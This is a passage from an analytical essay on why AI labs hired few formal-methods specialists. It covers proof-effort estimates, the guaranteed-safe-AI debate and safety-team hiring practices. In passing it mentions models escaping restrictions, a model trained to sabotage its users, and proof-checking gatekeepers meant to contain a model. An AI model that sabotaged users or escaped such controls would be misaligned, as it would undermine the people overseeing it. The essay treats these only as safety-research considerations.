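The calculation is crude, though, because it treats lines of code as if they were bricks. For a start, the 20 person-years included the cost of inventing methods. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that about nine of them had gone into general tools and libraries, which other projects could reuse, and 11 into proofs about the kernel itself. The team expected that proofs for a second kernel of the same kind would take about six. The choice of figure changes the answer by a factor of more than three:

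| Effort assumed for 8,700 lines | Lines per person-year | 1,200 lines | 5,000 lines | 500,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 person-years (everything) | 435 | 2.8 person-years | 11 person-years | 1,150 person-years |
| 11 person-years (kernel proofs only) | 791 | 1.5 person-years | 6.3 person-years | 630 person-years |
| 6 person-years (expected for a repeat) | 1,450 | 0.8 person-years | 3.4 person-years | 345 person-years |

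Proving that a program never reads the wrong part of memory also takes much less work than proving that it does everything its designers intended. Shull sets out five levels for defence software. Level one is an automatically extracted description of a system's architecture, level three includes a certificate of memory safety, and level five is full functional correctness with proofs of security against defined threats. seL4 belongs near the top. A lab that settled for level three would need far fewer specialists, and much of their work would be running automated tools.

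Other considerations make 1,150 person-years look too low. Half a million lines of code is about 57 times the size of the seL4 kernel, and 57 pieces form 1,596 possible pairs (57 × 56 ÷ 2). Most pairs would never interact, but for each pair that does, someone has to state what each piece may assume about the other and prove that the assumption holds. The seL4 team also designed its kernel with the proof in mind, whereas a lab's programmers wrote its training software to be fast. That software runs on thousands of chips at once and rounds its arithmetic at every step, which also makes proofs harder.

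Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes. The 30 verification practitioners interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), who came from companies and universities, confirmed that formal proofs demand a lot of expertise. They also described less-studied difficulties, such as keeping proofs up to date, too little control over automated tools, and poor usability. If a lab rewrote a tenth of its 500,000 lines each year, and proving the new code took as much work per line as proving the old, it would need about 115 specialists permanently. Proving a kernel that changes slowly can be worth the effort because the proof stays useful for many years, but an experimental codebase may change before its proof is finished.

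A sensible lab would avoid most of this by choosing a small part to verify. That part, like the car's trusted braking mechanism, might be the program that decides which files an AI agent can open, or the one that guards a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If that program had 5,000 lines, four specialists could verify it in less than three years even at the slowest rate in the table. *High Voltage*, from the verification company Galois, describes an even smaller project, in which Galois and Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel with help from AI. The code performs the "handshake" that opens a connection between two computers in WireGuard, a system for private networking. The Center for AI, Security and Technology at RAND, an American research institute, conceived and funded the project. Galois called the schedule infeasible for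 manual verification, which is plausible, since the job would take nearly three person-years at seL4's rate. But a few people could do that much work, so a lab could have attempted it without a large labour market to recruit from.

### What a proof about code leaves out

Even the full 1,150 person-years would not have produced a proof that a model is safe. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which no programmer wrote.

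Let run(W, x) be what the program actually outputs for weights W and input x, and let f(W, x) be what the mathematics of the network prescribes. A complete verification of the program would establish that

for every W and every x, run(W, x) = f(W, x).

The safety claim is about one particular trained model, with weights W₀:

for every permitted x, f(W₀, x) is acceptable.

The statement about the program holds for every possible set of weights, including those of a model trained to sabotage its users, so proving it doesn't show whether a model is good or bad. For example, a "network" with a single weight w could control a heater. The input x is the number of degrees by which the room is too cold, and the output w·x is the heating power. With w = 2 the device warms the room, and with w = −2 it cools a room that is already cold, but a verified multiplication routine computes the output correctly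 in both cases.

For the heater, a specialist could add the requirement that w be greater than zero. Large models have billions of weights, and none has such a plain meaning. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) says that verification needs, among other things, a model of the system, S, and a property it must satisfy, Φ. For a language model, S is available in a sense, because the lab has every weight. But S is enormous, and there is no agreed formula for a Φ such as "does not help anyone build a weapon". Galois' *Formal methods + AI* says that the vast majority of machine-learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification" and that current methods are insufficient. Galois sells formal verification and so has an interest in claiming the opposite, which makes the admission more credible, although it also has an interest in getting the missing research funded.

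This weakens the scarcity explanation, because a lab with a thousand proof engineers would still have had no method for proving what it most wanted to know. A defender could reply that the method is missing because so few people have worked on it, and that the shortage is of researchers who could invent one. That may be right, but then seL4 is a poor guide to the number of people needed, since it indicates the effort needed to apply an existing method.

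Verified infrastructure would still help a lab by making it harder for an outsider to steal a model or for a model to escape its restrictions. However, these benefits are not specific to AI safety. As *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* points out, people regard well-protected infrastructure as a public good anyway, so a lab could reasonably have left much of the work to governments and software companies.

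### The supply of machine-learning talent

Machine-learning talent was scarce too, yet the labs hired a lot of it. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) call access to technical talent the bottleneck for AI safety and alignment. They looked for untapped talent in IT consultancies, whose employees build software for other companies.

They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered services related to machine learning, with about 3.27 million employees in total. They then assessed employees' LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models, and combined the results in a statistical model. Their central estimate was 1,121 people with strong technical skills in machine-learning research, or about one employee in 2,900. The 80% interval runs from 252 to 3,165.

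That interval is wide because the estimate depends heavily on how the statistical model corrects for misclassified people. To check the method, two people independently rated 585 profiles. The final estimator recognised 79% of the people who had the skills and correctly rejected 92.6% of those who did not. Among 3.27 million employees, wrongly accepting the other 7.4% would add about 240,000 people by mistake. The method also counted only nine machine-learning researchers at Anthropic, which then had about 2,000 employees. Schons and colleagues themselves call this figure implausibly low and attribute it to assumptions that they had tuned for consultancies and that do not suit a frontier lab.

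A practical test gives some evidence that people who can do this work exist. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, more than half from outside the group of 403, about a two-month engagement. Twenty applied, and eight completed a three-day trial that required extending a method for making a model forget selected information. Three earned a recommendation and two a conditional one. Even very competent firms wanted a senior alignment researcher from outside to set the goals, so finding people to do the work was only part of the problem.

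The 1,121 people are a small part of the world's machine-learning talent, since the figure leaves out universities, technology companies and the labs. It also doesn't show how many formal-methods specialists there are. A similar search could count profiles that mention Lean, Isabelle or Coq, but it would have to separate people who have completed a large proof from students who once took a course.

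The comparison is more useful for showing how employers behave when they badly want a scarce skill. When Anthropic ran short of great engineers, it appealed for them publicly, and the labs later paid high salaries and let scientists from other fields retrain. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) reports that the big AI companies employed hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security by November 2025. Scarcity made these people expensive, but the labs still hired them. Scarcity could explain the absence of verification specialists only if it was much more severe, or if money could not quickly fix it.

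### Expertise, machine learning and the wish to work on safety

A shortage of specialists can mean too few formal-methods experts, too few who also know machine learning, or too few with both skills who want to work on AI safety. Each shortage would need a different remedy.

Shull and Miyazono both report a shortage of formal-methods experts in general. Some of it comes from how hard the tools are to use. Collins Aerospace (2026), an aerospace and defence company working on a DARPA project, noted that the tools' interfaces are designed for experts and that everyone else faces a learning curve. In that project, the company is studying whether ordinary product engineers could produce and maintain verified systems with help from generative AI. If better tools let those engineers do part of the work, the number of qualified people could rise quickly without any new doctorates. Without such tools,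 a lab would have had to outbid universities, chipmakers and defence contractors for people who already had steady work.

Formal-methods experts who also know machine learning are necessarily fewer. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes four distinct communities: formal-methods researchers, machine-learning theorists, builders of large models, and researchers who study how people and AI interact. Researchers from these communities were "just beginning" to approach AI safety, each from their own perspective. A lab could instead have paired a verification expert with a machine-learning engineer, but the two would have needed months or years to learn enough of each other's field to agree on what to prove. A manager with a model to release might well have preferred to hire someone who could do the work immediately.

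The wish to work on safety is the hardest of the three to measure. Some eminent specialists clearly had it. The verification researchers Sanjit Seshia, Clark Barrett and Alessandro Abate co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" with Dalrymple and others. But co-writing a paper is a much smaller commitment than leaving a professorship, and three professors are too few to staff the labs' safety teams. Their students are easier to hire.

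Career advice gave students worried about AI risk only mild encouragement to study formal methods. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to do a lot of good, rates formal verification "Sometimes recommended — under-researched". It based that rating on a shallow investigation, meaning interviews with several knowledgeable people and at least half a day of reading. The review suggested that improving proof assistants could be very valuable, and told readers they could enter the field through a degree or, if they had a background in computer science, by studying on their own. It does not mention a shortage of specialists, though in such a brief review that is only weak evidence that there was none. Still, a student who read it had no strong reason to spend five years learning Isabelle when the labs were asking for PyTorch.

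Invented numbers can illustrate how the three requirements combine. Suppose that 3,000 people can complete a large machine-checked proof, that one in ten of them knows machine learning well, and that one in ten of those would change jobs to work on AI safety. That leaves thirty people, enough to give each of the three labs a team larger than Christiano's at OpenAI. If the starting number is 300, only three people remain and no lab has a team. The scarcity explanation could therefore be right or badly wrong, depending on quantities that its supporters have not established.

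Someone who meets all three requirements is also a strong candidate for the labs' ordinary research jobs. A lab could hire that person to train models and never learn whether a verification project would have worked.

### Control theorists are easier to find

It is much less plausible that specialists in control theory were too scarce. *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey of research priorities in AI reliability and security, lists control theory and formal verification as separate areas, and their labour markets are also separate. Degrees in electrical, mechanical, aerospace and chemical engineering commonly include a course in control, so far more graduates have designed a feedback controller than have proved a program correct in a proof assistant.

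Most of these graduates would not have been ready to work on guaranteed safe AI. An introductory course teaches students to handle systems whose equations are known and fairly simple. The braking car has a state of two numbers, speed and distance, so an engineer could check a safety condition by brute force, trying 100 values of each, or 10,000 combinations. With ten variables, the same check needs 100¹⁰ combinations, or 10²⁰, so researchers look for certificates instead. A language model in conversation with a person has vastly more than ten variables, and nobody has equations for the person. Finding a barrier function for even a simplified version would be a research problem, and the control theorists who could make progress on it are certainly far fewer than the engineering graduates.

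Still, control engineers were unusually well placed to retrain. Jones thought a software engineer with the right mathematics could learn enough machine learning in a few months. Control engineers with a postgraduate degree have normally learned that mathematics, and many write simulation software. A lab that wanted their approach could have hired a few and given them six months to retrain.

Formal-methods specialists are hard to find, while people trained in control are fairly plentiful. If supply had decided whom the labs looked for, their advertisements should have mentioned control theory more often than formal methods. Neither field appears in the seven safety posts of 2026 examined earlier. This is a rough test, since the sample is too small to settle the matter and a lab might have wanted only the rare control theorist who could handle learned systems. But the absence of both fields,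 despite their different supplies of specialists, is what one would expect if the labs had little use for either.

### What a binding shortage would look like

An employer that cannot find the people it wants usually responds by raising the pay, relaxing the requirements, training its own staff or contracting the work out to a company such as Galois. If it expects the shortage to last, it can also fund doctorates, and a student who began one in 2020 could have been ready for work by 2025 or 2026. A shortage that lasted six years while the labs grew rapidly would therefore need its own explanation, and weak demand is one possibility.

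Scarcity can explain the lack of advertisements only if managers assumed that no suitable person would apply and so never created the post. This could easily have happened in a small team with two vacancies a year, where a failed search is a serious setback. It is less likely at a company with dozens of openings, since adding a line about proof assistants to the "preferred" column takes almost no effort. Managers who had considered the idea and given up would also have had reason to say so, as Jones did about engineers.

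If a shortage of specialists held the labs back, there should be advertised jobs for verification specialists, and perhaps for advanced control theorists, that the labs failed to fill. Those jobs would have stayed open for months or been readvertised with higher pay and looser requirements.

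## The case that labs did not want the skills

Labs may have advertised no formal-methods posts because their researchers thought the methods could not solve the problem they were working on. No frontier lab appears to have published that judgement as its own. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, gave the fullest statement of it in a short talk in October 2024.

### A software tester's view of proofs

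Hatfield-Dodds led Anthropic's assurance team, according to SE Radio's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds on Property-Based Testing in Python* (2023). Outside work, he helps maintain Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he estimated that about a million developers use Hypothesis. Speaking for himself and not for his employer, he said that he liked formal verification and wanted it to be part of safety research, but that many papers claimed too much for it.

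He had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and others drafted the guaranteed safe AI paper, and had declined an offer to be a co-author. He mentioned this in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the agenda. So at least one person inside a lab had looked closely at the agenda and rejected its main claims, though his talk is not evidence of what Anthropic thought or that he had any say in its hiring.

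His own tool instead searches for an input that breaks a property the user says should always hold. For the midpoint program in Java, the property is that the result lies between lo and hi. If such a tool draws both numbers evenly from the non-negative integers that Java can hold, about half of the pairs add up to more than the limit and produce a negative result. Ten random pairs would miss the error only about once in a thousand times. The proof in exact arithmetic did not reveal this error, but the tester doesn't need a model of the machine's arithmetic because the test runs on the machine.

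Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If one input in a billion causes harm, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. This is the main reason some people want proofs. Tegmark (2023) argued in *Provably Safe AI* that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible.

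### Billions of weights

Hatfield-Dodds's first point was that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Specialists could simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he said that their conclusions would then be irrelevant. Rounding can change the result of a calculation. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits calculates (1000 + 1) − 1000 as 0, because it rounds 1001 to 1000, but calculates (1000 − 1000) + 1 as 1. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does billions of such sums.

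Rounding is the easier part of the problem, because a proof can use a range for each number in place of an exact value. Omohundro described this technique, interval arithmetic, in the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024). He also gave an example of its main weakness. Suppose x is somewhere between 0 and 1. The expression x − x is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges forgets that both x's are the same number, and reports

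x − x ∈ [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

Cutting the input range into ten pieces shrinks the answer to [−0.1, 0.1]. But with 1,000 inputs, cutting each range into ten gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to check. The ranges can also widen at each layer of a network. If each of 100 layers doubled their width, the last ranges would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as wide as the first. A proof that the output lies in such a range would be correct but too imprecise to be useful. Better methods track how the numbers depend on one another, and researchers have used them to prove properties of small networks.

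Omohundro agreed that verifying the large networks behind current language models was unlikely to be practical, and Ammann largely agreed. Both replied that their proposals do not depend on it. In Omohundro's version, the model can do any computation, but it has to supply a proof that its proposed action meets a specification. Before the action is taken, a small trusted program called the gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation. The size of the weights is therefore a good objection to verifying the model itself, but not to using a gatekeeper.

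It is also, strictly speaking, an objection to present tools. A language model is a finite object, so exhaustive checking could in principle settle any precise claim about its answers to prompts of limited length. Omohundro went further, arguing from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. But the theorem puts no limit on the proof's length. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-fragment prompts, and nobody knows whether there is a way to avoid checking them all. The theorem also covers only what follows from a set of axioms, so someone first has to find axioms that describe the world correctly.

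### Moving the difficulty into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds's next argument rests on that need for a correct description. In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, the proof holds relative to a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objected that this only moves the problem to the world model, because somebody still has to show that it matches the world closely enough. He would rather that person spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

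Ammann answered that the model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is right whether the true figure is 20 or 49. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can really happen, along with some things that cannot. For the braking car, the 50 metres for a wet road and the extra 10 for slow brakes add up to such a bound. If the engineer is sure that the car slows by at least 4 m/s² and that the brakes engage within half a second, a rule that keeps it at least 60 metres from any obstacle at 20 m/s is safe for every road and set of brakes within those limits. On ice, where the car might slow by only 1 m/s², the distance would be 210 metres, and a car that always kept that far back would be very safe but impossible to drive through a town.

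Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that bounds of this kind could be both sound and informative. He liked the advocates' plan to monitor running systems for departures from the model, but said that monitoring would be pointless if they had a real guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee can be conditional. The engineer has proved that the car is safe if it slows by at least 4 m/s², and a sensor that detects ice shows when that condition no longer holds. But the need for a sensor supports his larger point that proof alone cannot show that the model matches the road.

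The two sides also argued about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proof that each sequence these machines made was safe for humans, which he said would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that nobody could make the machine produce anything else.

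This is far more feasible because checking a sequence against a list is a very simple specification, although making the machine tamper-proof is harder. The objection still partly holds, because the biological work now falls to the board. Ammann defended a more ambitious version, which would model how each protein in a virus interacts with proteins on the surface of human cells and refuse any sequence that might let the virus in. Ammann acknowledged that this was beyond current capabilities and would also block some useful gene therapies.

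Hatfield-Dodds bet against a much smaller project, which Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested: designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody could pick. Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000 that someone would produce a verified design and at least three matching locks by the end of 2026, and that the lock would then survive expert attempts to pick it in 2027. At those odds Goldhaber breaks even if the chance of success is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so accepting the bet did not mean that he expected to win. He later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The absence of projects is better evidence of a lack of interest than of impossibility. One reader pointed out that even for a lock, much of the difficulty is in defining "pick".

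### Dickson's objections and the replies

The other main critique Ammann answered was Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published in August 2024. Dickson's central example was the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

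In the discussion below Dickson's post, Omohundro answered with the example of bridges. Engineers have design rules that keep bridges standing for a very long time, and a proof assistant could certify that a particular design follows them. Another reader replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a weakness that the rules did not anticipate. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why engineers needed stronger formal models. But the reader's point is serious, since adversaries are the main reason to prefer proof to testing.

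Dickson made several other objections, and better tools would help with some of them much more than with others.

| Dickson's objection | Advocates' reply | Would better tools remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee about the world needs complete data on its starting state | A bound needs only a range for each starting value | Partly, but the ranges for people and societies may stay too wide to be useful |
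| Serious threats call for near-certainty, which proofs about physical systems cannot give | A proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm, such as 1% | No, because the limit is only as good as the world model |
| AI will help with proofs, but not soon enough with models and specifications | AI assistants can draft models for people to check | Yes for proofs; for models, only as far as people can check the drafts |
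| Nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof | Cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can link the two | Mostly, if people can trust the hardware |

AI has already made proofs easier to write, but no improvement in proof-writing would rule out mistakes about how the world works. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that AI agents have made formal methods practical in a way they were not five years earlier. One of its examples is Amazon's cloud business, which uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for stating who may do what in a computer system. People still have to decide whether they are proving the right thing. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, by a supporter of the methods, also says that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying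 we need provably safe AI?*, from campaigners against superintelligence, says that proving a superintelligence will behave well is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

Critics also found it hard to tell what the advocates were promising. Tegmark wanted the laws of physics to rule out harm, while Ammann wrote that guaranteed safe AI does not promise "100% safety". Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters limited the approach to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but called for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when explaining its importance. He admitted that the two positions often came from different people. Still, a research manager deciding whether to hire a verification team would have had to choose between the versions, and the more feasible ones covered less of what worried the lab.

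### Software that competes with machine learning

Another proposal is to use AI to write conventional programs and prove them correct, so that people rely less on neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured this, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He did not expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He thought people should use explicit software wherever it worked better, but that they would keep using neural networks for everything else and someone would have to deal with the risks. He also thought it would be hard to keep AI as only a tool, because anyone can put a tool in a loop that prompts it for the next action and carries it out.

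Omohundro replied that nobody had to give up machine learning. He claimed that an AI that accepts only formal specifications, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem people want solved. This may be true of scheduling trains or designing a circuit, but it is much less plausible for writing a tactful letter to a landlord, because nobody can write a formal specification of tact. He and Hatfield-Dodds mostly agreed about the danger of loops. Omohundro expected that even small models running on phones might become powerful enough to do harm, and concluded that society needed infrastructure that such models could not subvert. That would be useful, but most of the work would be outside the labs.

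Ammann, a leading advocate of guaranteed safe AI, thought the approach was well suited to managing electrical grids and supply chains but not promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. This is probably the best evidence for the view that the labs did not want formal-methods skills, since their best-known products were chatbots.

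Labs also build agents that write and run software, for which specifications are much easier to state, and they need to protect their model weights from theft. Hatfield-Dodds said that better software security would be great and could be part of a safety agenda, but that it was not really an AI safety agenda in itself. A lab that shared his view might have hired verification specialists for its security department but seen no reason to put them on its safety team.

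### How an agenda becomes a job description

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described an "iterative, empirical" method of trying to align highly capable models and learning what works and what fails. OpenAI planned to train models with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate AI output, and train them to do alignment research. All of this work needed people who could train models. The document ended by inviting research engineers and research scientists to apply for "this line of research". The next year OpenAI described alignment as a machine-learning problem and again asked for machine-learning experts.

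OpenAI also said it was investing too little in robustness and interpretability, and encouraged people who worked on them to apply. It was therefore willing to say what it lacked and recruit for it, as Anthropic later did with weapons specialists. OpenAI did not name formal verification as a gap, though this would have been an obvious place to do so if it had wanted verification research and been unable to staff it.

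But OpenAI's agenda left some room for formal methods. It relied on alignment research being much easier to evaluate than to produce, and machine-checked proofs are an extreme example of work that is easier to check than to produce. *Asking the Right Question* recommends formal methods for this reason. A person reads the short statement of what the AI has proved, and a proof checker checks the long proof. OpenAI's examples of its work on evaluation were summarising books, answering questions with quotations from the web, criticising the model's own answers, and a set of difficult coding tasks. Only the coding tasks lend themselves to formal specifications. OpenAI could have hired a verification specialist to work on them without changing its view of alignment.

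It may have considered this and rejected it, or nobody may have suggested it. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote the document, planned the research around methods they had helped develop, and they might have done so whatever they thought of theorem proving.

### What weak demand predicts

If labs did not want formal-methods skills, employees who had them should mostly have worked on other things, such as model training, software testing or security. A shortage of experts cannot fully explain why a lab that employs a verification expert has no verification project.

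On this account, a larger supply of specialists should also have made little difference. Suppose 30 qualified people apply to labs that have no verification posts, and three get ordinary research jobs. If new doctoral programmes double the number of applicants, perhaps six are hired, but they still have no verification project to join. Under the scarcity explanation, the extra applicants would have allowed a lab to start one.

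## The case that hiring channels favour people like those already there

According to this explanation, safety teams filled many posts through training programmes and personal recommendations, and empirical researchers controlled both. They chose people whose work they knew how to judge, and those people later chose others in the same way. This would produce a narrow mix of skills even if nobody had decided against formal methods. A lab with useful verification work and a capable specialist who wanted to do it could fail to find each other.

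### Two rounds of interviews

The main evidence comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with established mentors and had trained more than 630 people by 2026. In the winter and spring of 2024 its staff held 31 anonymous interviews, lasting from half an hour to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. In the last quarter of 2025 MATS held 23 more with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted and analysed all 23.

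Both reports summarise impressions. MATS did not publish how many interviewees held each view or how many of them worked at frontier labs, so a statement about "labs" could rest on three conversations or ten. Because the 2024 interviews were anonymous, nobody outside MATS can check whether OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the same things. MATS also asked existing organisations what they needed, and an organisation is most likely to ask for more of what it already uses. One reader said that asking them how many original thinkers they wanted was like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

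The 2024 report was also limited by its definition of technical AI safety. MATS defined it as research on current and future technological paradigms, and preferred theory with a strong experimental foundation. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a reader objected that theoretical mathematics is "quintessentially technical" with or without a link to experiments, and suggested calling the report's subject "on-paradigm" work instead. The same reader thought that people doing such work inevitably look where looking is easiest, like the man who searches for his keys under the streetlight. Another replied that researchers can sometimes build a new streetlight, and that mathematical approaches would attract money more easily if they made predictions that researchers could test on a model.

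The objection to the definition is sound, because an interviewer who starts from that definition is unlikely to find unmet demand for theorem provers, even if it exists. The two reports are therefore weak evidence about whether labs would have liked formal-methods specialists, but much better evidence about how labs chose among the candidates they saw.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who get results quickly and use each one to choose the next experiment. MATS's examples included Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Connectors link experiments to theory and set new directions, as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger did. Most Connectors can also design and run experiments. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it but are most useful as managers and communicators.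 MATS acknowledged that many experienced people do not fit neatly into one type.

Frontier labs ranked Iterators first and Amplifiers second. They particularly wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine-learning background, because their safety teams had a large backlog of experiments to run. They also set a very high standard in software development for almost every role. Small safety organisations and the funders of independent researchers also ranked Iterators first. Only organisations of 10 to 30 people ranked Amplifiers above Iterators.

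Few employers wanted Connectors, but many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. MATS concluded that the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors and decided to weight its own intake towards Iterators, whom it found easier to identify, train and place in jobs. This was a sensible response to what employers had said, but it also meant that the next group of candidates would look more like the people the labs already employed.

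In late 2025 the labs still preferred Iterators for current research, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work.

### Where a proof engineer would fit

One of the people behind the 2024 report recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. That makes 61 or 62 hires, and the Iterators' share is

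50 ÷ 62 ≈ 81% or 50 ÷ 61 ≈ 82%,

or about four in five. Connectors are between 1.6% and 3.2%. In a team of 25, the size of Superalignment at its end, the same proportions would give 20 Iterators, four Amplifiers and less than one Connector.

Proof engineers, who write machine-checked proofs about software, resemble Iterators in having a fast feedback loop, since a proof assistant often accepts or rejects a step within seconds. But they cannot clear a backlog of experiments on language models, and they would do badly on the signs MATS suggested for recognising Iterators. Between two postdocs with equal time in academia and equally good work, MATS would pick the one with substantially more papers or code contributions. Between two people with the same score on a programming test, it would pick the one who finished sooner. At the seL4 project's rate, someone who had spent four years on a verified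 kernel would have about 1,740 lines of verified code to show, and perhaps one paper.

A specialist who wanted to bring verification to a lab would be proposing a new research agenda, which is a Connector's job. Of more than sixty places, one or two were for Connectors, and competition for them was strong. When MATS asked one interviewee whether the organisation could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good". Inexperienced Connectors also tended to contribute little at first, because they needed a long time to absorb the field's debates. Someone who had managed a verification team could have joined as an Amplifier, but would then have spent their time managing other people's experiments.

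This does not show that the labs' preferences excluded formal methods. The three labels describe how people work, and most proof engineers on a team that already had a verification agenda would be ordinary Iterators. But starting such a team would be difficult, because the first specialist would need one of the rarest kinds of job.

### An objection from Anthropic's interpretability team

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking soon after the 2024 report came out. At the time, the team considered managers its most important hires and had struggled to find them. The team member also thought that MATS had undervalued research engineers. The team had just published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which identified millions of concepts inside one of Anthropic's models, and the team member said this would have been impossible without engineers who solved very hard problems.

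A co-author of the report replied that a role's importance differs from the number of people needed to fill it. A good manager lets a team take on five to ten more Iterators and might be responsible for half the team's output, but the team needs only one. The co-author considered research engineers close to Iterators, though with different technical requirements, and predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements for managers if the shortage seriously slowed its growth.

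The reply is convincing on the numbers, but the commenter was right that a ranking by headcount hides the most influential posts. Managers affect the mix of skills because they choose staff. Anthropic wanted managers with experience of a research or engineering environment, skill with people, and enthusiasm for the team's existing research agenda. The last requirement is reasonable, but it makes a new manager unlikely to arrive with a plan to hire logicians.

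By January 2026 Anthropic had no open posts for research managers in interpretability, though it was hiring engineers and scientists for the team. It may have found the managers it wanted or promoted them from within, as many safety organisations do. But 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports that Ryan Kidd, who co-runs MATS, saw a shortage of research managers across the field as a substantial bottleneck, partly because most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. Kidd thought that excellent research managers need not be great researchers and could come from project management or executive coaching. People from other professions therefore had a way in, but as managers of the existing work.

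### Why a reference beats a doctorate

In its 2025 interviews, MATS found that the scarcest people in technical safety were senior researchers able to supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so even a well-funded organisation may be unable to take on beginners. It becomes extremely selective and hires people who need little help. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but could not use them because of internal headcount limits.

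Employers outside the labs made similar demands. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running". A strong record in another field could make up for a lack of experience in AI safety, provided the candidate had thought seriously about AI risk. That would suit an accomplished verification engineer. However, the organisations each had fewer than 50 staff, and BlueDot recommends its own course as evidence of a candidate's motivation. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), an automatically extracted copy of a job advertisement, lists a reference check as the last stage of hiring for one Anthropic programme, though many employers in all industries check references.

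Advertised vacancies were also mostly for experienced people. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) describes one of the exceptions, a programme open to people with no previous machine-learning experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), a personal project, counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on one day in June 2026. About four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and about 32 (46%) had an explicitly senior title. The count excludes the frontier labs and jobs filled through personal contacts.

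Employers want the most reliable evidence they can get when a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. MATS's interviewees gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. They discounted ordinary academic references because, as one said, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

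An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 100 people apply from a safety fellowship and 100 from university verification groups, and ten in each group would do well at the lab. A well-known safety researcher recommends eight of the ten good fellows and, by mistake, nine of the other 90. Of the 17 recommended fellows, eight, or 47%, would do well. The professors recommend all 100 of their students, so a recommended student still has a 10% chance of doing well. A careful manager will hire the fellows, although the two groups are equally good.

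The verification students could improve their chances with a reference from someone the manager knows. But a safety researcher who has never written a formal proof may be unable to tell an excellent proof engineer from a competent one, and the professors who can may not know anyone at the lab. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, based on a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, reports their advice to publish work, attend events and get to know people in the field. This is good advice for an individual, but formal-methods specialists as a group publish at other conferences and meet other people, so following it means joining a new professional community before applying for a job.

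The same survey also offers some evidence that demand was weak. When asked which candidates were hardest to find, the leaders named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who knew about AI safety, but not formal-methods specialists. A leader who badly needed a verification expert would probably have noticed the gap, though the leaders might have missed it because they knew nobody with those skills.

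### Fellowships as the way in

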